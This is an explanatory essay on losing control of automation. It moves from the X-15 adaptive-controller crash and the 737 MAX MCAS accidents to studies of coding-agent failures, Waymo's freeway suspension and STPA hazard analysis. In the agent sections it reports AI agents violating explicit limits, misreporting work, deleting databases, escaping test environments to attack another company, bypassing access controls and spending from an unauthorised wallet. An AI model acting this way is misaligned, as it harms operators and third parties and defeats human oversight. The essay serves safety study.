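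Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two kinds of signal that could make this rule set the gain wrongly. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some of the frequencies the filter passes, so they could lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, letting the gain rise past the critical value. Thompson and Welsh found that the gain was usually somewhat too high or too low, but pilots seldom noticed.

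### The flight

Above the atmosphere, the pilot turned the aircraft with small rockets called reaction controls. The MH-96 switched them on when its average gain rose above the 90 per cent level and off when it fell below 60 per cent. This normally worked because a high gain meant thin air, but anything that lowered the gain by mistake could switch off the rockets when the pilot needed them.

The flight began normally at 10:30:07. At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wing tip began to arc, sending electrical noise through the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. The noise repeatedly drove the gain down, which kept the reaction controls off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere. Thompson and Welsh point out that nothing in the cockpit indicated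 this. By coincidence, the reaction controls had just come back on each time Adams was due to manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

From 10:31:40 the pilot rocked the wings for an experiment, exceeding the planned angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:33:05, just after the aircraft peaked at more than 260,000 feet, he switched to a left-hand stick that operated the rockets directly. He then apparently misread his attitude display and turned the nose further off course. At 10:33:39 he said that the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin. By then the aircraft was travelling sideways at about five times the speed of sound.

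The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, after three turns, in an inverted dive at 45 degrees. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so the gain had risen to its maximum. The aircraft was descending into denser air, where the critical gain was much lower. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

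### Separating the causes

The electrical fault was unrelated to adaptation. NASA (2015) explains that the experiment used a commercial motor with a high-voltage component that the designers didn't know about. It had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so they assumed it would be safe higher up. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr list as an underlying cause management's failure to require environmental tests for such equipment.

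Adams's main attitude display had a normal mode and a precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally. He selected the precision mode at 10:31:34, but Barshi and colleagues found that his later responses fitted the normal mode, a clear case of mode confusion. The cockpit panel had an indicator light for the precision mode, but NASA names the lack of a mode indication on the display itself as a primary contributing factor.

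Ground control had evidence of trouble for almost three minutes before the spin. The data from the aircraft had become erratic, its reported altitude and speed disagreed with radar, and one member of the ground team had told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. Yet 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the controller told him he was in "real good shape". According to NASA, this happened because the ground staff assumed the pilot understood the situation better than they did. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

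Adams was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, and the evidence indicates he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. But he was extremely busy, and as far as he could tell, the MH-96 was working.

The original accident board gave some weight to a different explanation, that Adams was prone to vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and adding a heading indicator to the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

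### How much of the blame belongs to adaptation?

In 1970, Thompson and Welsh of NASA's Flight Research Center attributed the loss of the X-15 only partly to adaptation, because a faster actuator or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they wrote that adaptation "cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. They also doubted that many aircraft needed adaptation. The other two X-15s had handled satisfactorily with fixed gains at more than six times the speed of sound.

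Dydek and colleagues at MIT and Boeing put more of the blame on the particular adaptive design. They simulated the aircraft's motion in three dimensions, using a reconstruction of the MH-96 and an automatic controller in place of the pilot. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain system began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) identifies the problem as the MH-96's lack of a proof of stability.

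This simulation is weak evidence about what happened in 1967. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the events from the radio transcript, without recorded flight data, and chose a fault that would produce similar behaviour. Thompson and Welsh had data from the flight, which show that noise lowered the gain and switched off the reaction controls. The simulated aircraft had no reaction controls, so the simulation couldn't reproduce their loss. The simulated aircraft also failed to recover from the spin, whereas Adams did recover.

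The simulation shows that a newer controller can handle a severe fault that defeats the old design. But its designers built it specifically to cope with weakened and saturated controls, which was the fault they then tested. They concluded that modern controllers would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but one simulated failure can't support so broad a claim. The newer controller is proven to remain stable after any partial loss of a control surface if the aircraft's dynamics are linear, but in Dydek's own tests the full simulated aircraft did not always remain stable. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and examines how the old controller "might have led to" the crash.

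NASA's 2014 review treated adaptation as one part of a larger failure. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, part of that review, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) combined reconstructed flight data with an analysis and simulation of the MH-96. They concluded that faults in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments affected both Adams's decisions and the aircraft's motion.

The reviewers explained the final oscillation with describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method. It replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a maximum speed, with the gain and delay it would have for a regular oscillation of a given size. An oscillation can sustain itself if a signal returns from a trip around the control loop with the same size and timing. At one cycle every second and a half, a control surface limited to 26 degrees a second can follow swings of about 6 degrees to either side. It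 falls behind larger swings, and the extra delay can keep the oscillation going. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

The disagreement is partly about which change to the flight to consider. Without the faulty motor, the flight would probably have been routine, and an early decision to end the mission would very likely have prevented the crash. But adaptation contributed in two ways. The adaptive system's response to electrical noise led to the loss of the reaction controls, and the system kept a gain from thin air as the aircraft descended into dense air. A fixed gain suitable for the dive would have avoided the second error, although it would have given Adams less help at the top of the climb.

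### Mode changes in airliners

The two-mode display in the X-15 was an early example of a problem that became common in airliners. Woods and Sarter studied it by surveying and talking to pilots, collecting reports of incidents on ordinary flights, and watching crews fly complete missions in simulators.

The changes that crews missed were often indirect, meaning that the automation made them because of how it interpreted an earlier instruction, its internal logic, or outside conditions it sensed. For example, an autopilot told to climb to 10,000 feet switches from climbing to levelling off near that height without another command. If the pilot has misunderstood which mode is active, the aircraft may continue past 10,000 feet. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

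The simulator sessions produced direct evidence of such problems. In ordinary flying, these problems happened occasionally, usually without serious consequences, but they contributed to a small number of accidents. Woods and Sarter attribute the difference largely to crews' skill and workarounds. A serious accident usually happens only when something else also goes wrong, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unusual situation.

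Woods and Sarter describe what they call the "going sour" accident, in which a small, recoverable problem gets worse through a series of misunderstandings between the crew and the automation. One reason is that when something goes wrong, the crew has more information to handle and may also have to instruct or check the automation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that there wasn't enough time to teach the systems fully, and that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Adams's failure to disengage the MH-96 shows how hard that can be.

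### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automation can surprise an operator without adapting its parameters. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia after their crews failed to overcome a system called MCAS. Boeing had added it to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous model. MCAS applied a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

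In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues focus on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, because its crew didn't know that MCAS existed. The left sensor was giving a false reading. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and other alerts followed because the left and right instruments disagreed. The crew were therefore already confused when they retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to operate.

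MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain corrected it with a thumb switch each time and kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations, but he never mentioned these corrections aloud. When he handed over control, the first officer didn't correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Small shortfalls can add up quickly. For example, if each activation moves the tail by two units and the pilot reverses only one and a half, the tail is five units out of position after ten activations.

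The crew also faced a hidden exception. If a faulty autopilot moved the tail to push the nose down, pulling back on the column would stop the motor that moved it. But pilots would naturally be pulling back when MCAS was meant to act, so the designers disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active. Pilots couldn't tell whether the cut-out was disabled, so behaviour that was completely predictable to a designer appeared random to them. Barshi, Degani and colleagues argue that comparing a formal model of the machine with a model of the pilot's understanding could have exposed the conflict before the aircraft flew.

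Pilots could in principle have learned the MCAS rule from a manual, but that might not have been enough. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it. The MH-96 was even harder to predict, because a pilot who knew its rule perfectly would also have needed to know the current gain, which depended on the noise, commands and motion of the previous minutes.

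### What accidents can't measure

Accident investigations are good for finding out how a failure happened, but they provide very little evidence about how often adaptive control causes accidents. The X-15 records, for example, show how a self-adjusting gain can disable a seemingly separate system, an interaction few people would have thought to test in a laboratory.

The adaptive X-15 had one fatal accident in 65 flights, while the other two aircraft had none in 134. But if all the flights had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would still have had about a one in three chance (65 in 199) of happening to the adaptive aircraft. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its fatal accident rate runs from about one in 2,600 flights to one in 12. The aircraft also flew different missions, so even a clear difference in rates would not have shown that the controller caused it.

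Investigators also know how the flight ended, and Woods and Sarter warn that this hindsight makes missed opportunities look obvious. The controller's reassurances to Adams sound reckless now, but a fair assessment would compare them with radio calls from flights that had similar warnings and landed safely. Woods and Sarter also cite the common estimate that human performance contributes to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps. That estimate has the same problem, because it leaves out the mishaps that pilots prevented.

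The safety benefits of automation are easy to overlook because a prevented accident leaves no wreckage. Woods and Sarter accept that cockpit automation has had positive effects on safety. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), an X-15 returning from high altitude without any automatic stabilisation would probably not have survived re-entry. The X-15's adaptive controller, the MH-96, also stopped dangerous oscillations earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers did, and had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. In the same report, a pilot called the aircraft "vastly superior" in that part of the flight, partly because it left the pilot time to check the instruments.

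NASA continued to develop adaptive control after studying the accident. Its engineers reviewed launch-vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 and found that better guidance and control might have mitigated more than 40 per cent of the failures that began with some other malfunction. For the Space Launch System rocket, they kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that increases the controller's response when the rocket is far off course and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's motion, including extreme cases.

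## How do people lose control of AI agents and driverless cars today?

The best detailed evidence on how people lose control of coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, comes from public bug reports. No accident board investigates when an agent deletes the wrong files, but the operator often files a report, sometimes with logs and settings attached. Driverless cars have better statistics because their makers can count every mile.

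### The perceived control contract

An operator who approves every command keeps close control of a coding agent but saves little time. Many people therefore let the agent proceed without asking again, relying on it to stay within some boundary. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, calls this boundary the perceived control contract.

The boundary on an agent's actions may come from a blocking rule in the settings, a sentence typed into the chat, a label on the screen or what the agent did last week. Software enforces the blocking rule, but the model may not follow the typed sentence, and the agent may not behave as it did last week. Yan found that operators treat all of these as one boundary when they appear together.

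Yan searched public bug reports for the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). A script ranked 1,161 reports by how clearly they described a consequential action, an expectation about control and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan screened 106 reports, 16 from an earlier search and 90 from the top of the ranking, and reconstructed 30 episodes. In each episode, the agent took a consequential action, and either it crossed a limit the operator expected to hold or the operator's attempt to stop it or recover failed.

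Yan then compared what the operator had relied on with what the software enforced, and found four kinds of gap.

| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the operator couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing disabled an operator's project permissions for three days |
| Unseen capability: the operator didn't know the tool could do something | 5 | An operator's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved changes to a project |
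| Instruction mistaken for an enforced rule | 5 | An operator asked to see old notes before deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones |
| Broken hard control: the operator understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | A schedule capped at 17 runs started 116 |

In one case of unclear enforcement, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder of a project, which was a documented feature, and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked in that folder. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated file-reading tool. Its instructions in automatic mode were to prefer shell commands, which are text commands to the operating system, so it edited the files without loading the rules. One command wrote an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed days later, when the version-control program Git began treating the file as binary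 data. By then the backups were damaged too, so restoring one brought the damage back.

A Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from ever deleting a branch, a separate line of work in Git, or running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 blocking rules as loaded and active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the software loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands. The user recovered the branch from a remote copy, but any work stored only on that machine would have been lost.

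The Gemini user had a correct mental model, but the software was faulty. As in mode confusion, the Claude Code user had a wrong mental model of software that worked as designed, but the mistake was about which actions the rules covered. Yan's 17-to-3 split suggests that most of these failures would have happened even if every control had worked perfectly.

Hidden limits can also stop an agent from doing what its operator wants. In three episodes, the software blocked an action that the operator had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and turned off approval requests, but the tool still did not delete the exact files they had named. The only explanation they got was that the deletion was "blocked by policy", and they could not approve it because approvals were turned off. A hidden setting for each task had overridden the one shown on the screen.

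### When operators notice, and whether they can stop it

In the 30 episodes described, no operator noticed the problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five after it but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. Operators fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and tried but failed to contain it in another eight. They did not try to intervene in five episodes, and the outcome of the remaining three is unknown.

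The zero partly reflects how Yan selected episodes. Yan included only those in which something consequential had already happened, so a case in which an operator spotted a dangerous command and refused it would not have qualified. The low rate of containment is more worrying, because operators who stepped in often dealt with the symptom and left the cause in place. One typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Another operator reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", and the logs contain 15 identical failures.

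Yan's counts cannot show how often such failures happen or which product is safest, because Yan chose these 30 episodes from reports with enough detail to reconstruct what happened. One person coded all the episodes, with an AI assistant proposing some of the categories, and never did a planned recheck of about a fifth of them. Yan also left 510 promising reports unread, although the last batch read was still revealing new kinds of technical fault. Recoding a few episodes would not reverse the 17-to-3 split, but a different selection of reports might.

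### How often do coding agents go wrong?

To estimate a rate, researchers also need records of the occasions when nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 work sessions from 1,639 software projects whose programmers had made their logs public. A language model picked out episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a random 200 of the remainder and judged 93 per cent genuine.

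The agent violated an explicit instruction or limit in 38 per cent of the episodes. It misread what the programmer wanted in 27 per cent and misreported its work in 23 per cent, for example by saying that a broken feature worked. It wrote faulty code in 18 per cent and went beyond the request in 10 per cent. An episode could fall into several categories, and many episodes were ordinary mistakes rather than losses of control.

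Most of the episodes did little damage. In 90.5 per cent of them, the programmer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. That is about one for every 1,900 sessions. The figure is rough, because the language model's ratings of severity matched the experts' on only 64 per cent of a test sample. The study also misses problems that programmers fixed without comment.

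The programmers may have kept the damage low. Only 9 per cent of the episodes were visibly resolved, but in 91 per cent of those the agent corrected the problem after the programmer objected, and in 3 per cent it did so without prompting. Tang and colleagues therefore doubt that the low rate of damage will last as people leave agents to work alone for longer.

Their comparison of two ways of working gives some support for this. Programmers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those who use one from a command line tend to delegate larger tasks. Command-line users had to correct the agent less than half as often per message. But when their agents caused damage, the damage affected the wider project or outside systems in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for editor users. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so closer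 supervision may explain only part of the difference.

The number of problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Violated instructions and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, though they did not necessarily become more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honest reporting because working code is easier to measure.

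For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 public reports about 13 coding models and tools and searched them for safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. They used three language models to narrow the reports to 789, then had three people read those and confirm 547 failures. Of these, 221 involved violating an instruction or limit, 134 involved a destructive action such as deleting data, and 100 involved bypassing access controls. In 86 cases, the agent claimed without evidence to have done something. More than 65 per cent of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up systems.

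One operator asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and didn't warn the operator about the cost. The operator found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a set-up that should have cost about $30. Monitoring for forbidden commands would not have caught the problem, because the agent was allowed to run every command it used.

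Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures (60 per cent) as high or critical in severity. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.07 per cent that Tang and colleagues found hard to reverse, because people are much more likely to file a public report about a deleted project than about an irritating edit. The scales also differ, because a failure that took a lot of work to repair could count as high in severity even if the operator recovered everything.

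In both studies, the most common failure was violating an explicit instruction or limit, at 38 and 40 per cent. In Yan's sample, by contrast, only five of the 30 operators had mistaken an instruction for an enforced rule. The studies selected and classified failures differently, which may partly explain the contrast. Yan's work also suggests that some of the apparent disobedience may be unclear enforcement, because an agent that never loaded a rule can look just like one that ignored it in a chat log.

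### Incidents that companies have described

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the working database of the company PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the backups disappeared too. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to this account, nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the operator's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

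Railway already gave anyone who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command through the interface that other programs use, where deletion was immediate. The safeguard worked as built but covered only one of the two routes, much like the rules in the Claude Code user's subfolder. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that the token creation process did not make it obvious how much access each type of token gave.

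AI companies, acting as operators, can also lose control of agents they are testing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), two of OpenAI's most capable models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included signs that the models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their own systems had gone out of control.

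OpenAI then started publishing incidents on a disclosure page. By mid-October the page listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent doing a research task bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

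Both agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The first repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, and the second questioned whether it had permission, but both went ahead. OpenAI had this written evidence of the problem from the start, but nobody acted on it in time. An automated grader marked some of the first agent's answers as correct, and such grading during training can encourage reward hacking. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour.

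Some of the unexpected actions on the list did no harm. OpenAI's agents also used US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the company found that the agents had read only public information from the commission and changed nothing there. The 19 incidents are only those that OpenAI found and published, so they don't show how often agents act unexpectedly.

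### Waymo's freeway suspension

Passengers in a driverless taxi choose a destination but cannot steer, so the operator is the company that runs the fleet. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Police do this to hold back every lane at once, which doesn't work if a car overtakes them.

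The department called the cars' repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken steps to correct the problem. After the new order, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

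This was a partial loss of control. Waymo could still stop its cars, and it did. But after May it also wanted to keep them out of closed work zones, and by November it still could not do so reliably.

Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's statement that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported two recalls, one for a fault that Waymo could not yet fix.

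### How surprising cars can cause fewer injuries

The same Fortune article reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The studies of coding agents include no such comparison because they did not measure how often programmers make similar mistakes without an agent.

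This record doesn't rule out behavior that nobody foresaw, partly because injury rates omit dangerous incidents in which nobody is hurt. If a car unexpectedly drives into a closed work zone but injures nobody, the injury rate doesn't rise.

Another reason is that an average can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. The overall crash rate is

R = Σ pᵢrᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of miles driven in situation i and rᵢ is the crash rate there. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles. A fleet with 82 per cent fewer would have 18. Now suppose that 10,000 of those miles pass through work zones, where humans have five injury crashes per million miles. They would have an average of 0.05 crashes there in total. If the driverless fleet had 17 crashes elsewhere and one in a work zone, it would still have 82 per cent fewer crashes overall. But one crash in 10,000 miles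 is 100 per million, so in work zones the fleet would be 20 times as dangerous as human drivers. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real rate in work zones may be much better.

Even 270 million miles of driving can't rule out every rare kind of accident. If a certain kind has never happened in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 270 million miles, that is one accident every 90 million miles. If Waymo's rides average five miles, the fleet drives 90 million miles in about 36 weeks, so a kind of accident that has never happened could still happen more than once a year.

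Driverless cars also share software, so when one misreads a row of cones, others are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas the next human driver may well get it right. Three Waymo cars entered the closure on Route 101. A fleet's accidents can therefore come in clusters, even if its long-run accident rate is low.

The average also does not show who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car and benefit from its good record, but road workers behind the cones did not make that choice, and their safety depends on drivers staying out. A fleet can reduce total injuries while increasing the danger to a small group.

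A reasonable argument against the suspension is that, if the 82 per cent figure holds on freeways, passengers who switch to human-driven cars will have more injury crashes than they would with Waymo. But the figure is an average over all the roads Waymo used, and mistakes at freeway speeds tend to do more harm. Waymo had also already tried once to fix this fault and failed. The case for the suspension is therefore strongest for freeways with work zones, and would be weaker for other freeways if Waymo could reliably tell the two apart.

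## Can designers find unforeseen behaviour before a system is used?

In more than half of the episodes Yan reconstructed, operators noticed a problem only after it had done damage. Designers can look for such problems earlier by analysing the design on paper, by having a computer search a simplified model of it, and by testing the finished system. These methods can all reveal behaviour that nobody foresaw. But the results describe the system as it was when it was examined, and adaptive automation keeps changing.

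### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The server-room controller, which saved energy by running the room at 27 degrees instead of 23, is simple enough to analyse using all four.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here the losses are damaged servers and an interrupted service. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a part in the hazard, as in "the cooling unit fails", because it makes other causes easy to overlook. A better hazard is that the room is too warm for anyone to save the servers if the cooling stopped. Reversing this hazard gives a constraint,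 the 25-degree limit that leaves the technician seven minutes to react.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The technician is at the top, and can change the temperature limit and start the spare cooling unit. The controller is below the technician and sets the power of the main unit. The main unit and the room are at the bottom. Suppose the technician gets an alarm when the main unit stops, and otherwise sees only a monthly energy report. The diagram then already shows a gap, because the technician has to reach the room in time but has no information about how much time there would be.

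In the third step, the analysts identify when each control action would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe in four ways. The method treats people and machines alike.

| Type | Controller: cooling the room | Technician: running the spare unit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Adds no cooling when the servers start heavy work in a room already at 25 degrees | Does not run it after the main unit stops |
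| Given wrongly | Sets the cooling so low that the room settles at 27 degrees | Runs it alongside the main unit and overloads the power supply |
| Mistimed | Adds cooling only after the heavy work has warmed the room | Starts it too late, which at 27 degrees means after five minutes |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | Stops the extra cooling while the servers are still hot | Stops it before the main unit has recovered |

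Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, but someone still has to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe, such as the servers starting heavy work.

The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. The controller might let the room settle at 27 degrees because its designer set the limit there and programmed it to save energy. It might add too little cooling because the thermometer hangs beside a cold-air vent, or because it overestimates the strength of a cooling unit with a dirty filter. Leveson and Thomas treat a controller's tuning as a set of assumptions about the process, so the scenarios should also cover the drifting estimates of an adaptive controller. The analysts have to ask whether those estimates are right today and what could make them wrong next year.

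In other scenarios, a correct command might have no effect. The technician might try to start the spare unit, but it shares a circuit with the one that failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case from 2013, in which an aircraft's battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, but the malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered them.

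### What a search for broken parts misses

In older methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, analysts consider each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In the server room, they would note that the cooling unit has a spare, and might estimate that the main unit stops once in ten years. That estimate is the same at 23 degrees as at 27, because the controller doesn't make the unit less reliable. The controller reduces the time left to respond if the unit stops, which is not a property of any one part.

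Leveson and Thomas collect real cases in which nothing broke. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson used as an example in 2004, followed the same pattern. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. This would not have mattered under the original plan, in which the software started after the legs had unfolded. The engineers started it earlier to spread the load on the processor, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Separate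 tests of the sensors, legs and software would have shown each working as specified.

The same method can uncover mode confusion. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) describes its use on automated parking with General Motors. The analysts started from an unsafe action, such as the driver not braking for an obstacle, and worked back to a false belief that could explain it. In one scenario, the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, which switches the parking system off, but still believes the car is steering itself.

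According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson created the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA is also a worst-case analysis that doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a designer with a long list of scenarios and a small budget has to decide separately which to deal with first.

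### STPA for AI systems

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They wrote a table of prompts based on the characteristics of AI to help analysts with the third and fourth steps. One prompt covers the case where an operator believes that a model pursues one goal, training rewarded a slightly different one, and the tests don't distinguish between the two. This happened when Mishra and colleagues trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A.

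Several of the prompts concern people more than machines. A company may know it should switch off a system but depend on it too much to do so. It may relax a precaution because nothing has gone wrong yet, when it has only been lucky. Its staff may be slower than the AI they supervise. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to watch chats for bomb threats, and found that many of the prompts applied.

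Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their table covers only the operation of one simple arrangement, in which a person controls a system that contains AI. It leaves out automated AI controllers, such as an AI version of the server-room controller, as well as groups of interacting agents and systems that modify their own training. They also did not compare STPA with other methods, and they add that, as far as they know, no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

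The omission of systems that modify themselves matters most for adaptive automation, because the analysts draw the control structure once. If a tool later gains a new capability or connection, the diagram may no longer match it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a coding agent working inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action it identified is the safety team stopping the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company's approval process takes too long or the warning is waiting in a queue. Tests of the model alone would reveal neither cause. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

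Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards they found occur in practice. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. This may make analyses more consistent, but it can't supply facts that none of the analysts know.

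### Model checking for automation surprises

Model checking lets a computer search the parts of a system that consist of modes for unforeseen behaviour more thoroughly than a person can. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrated the technique on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions.

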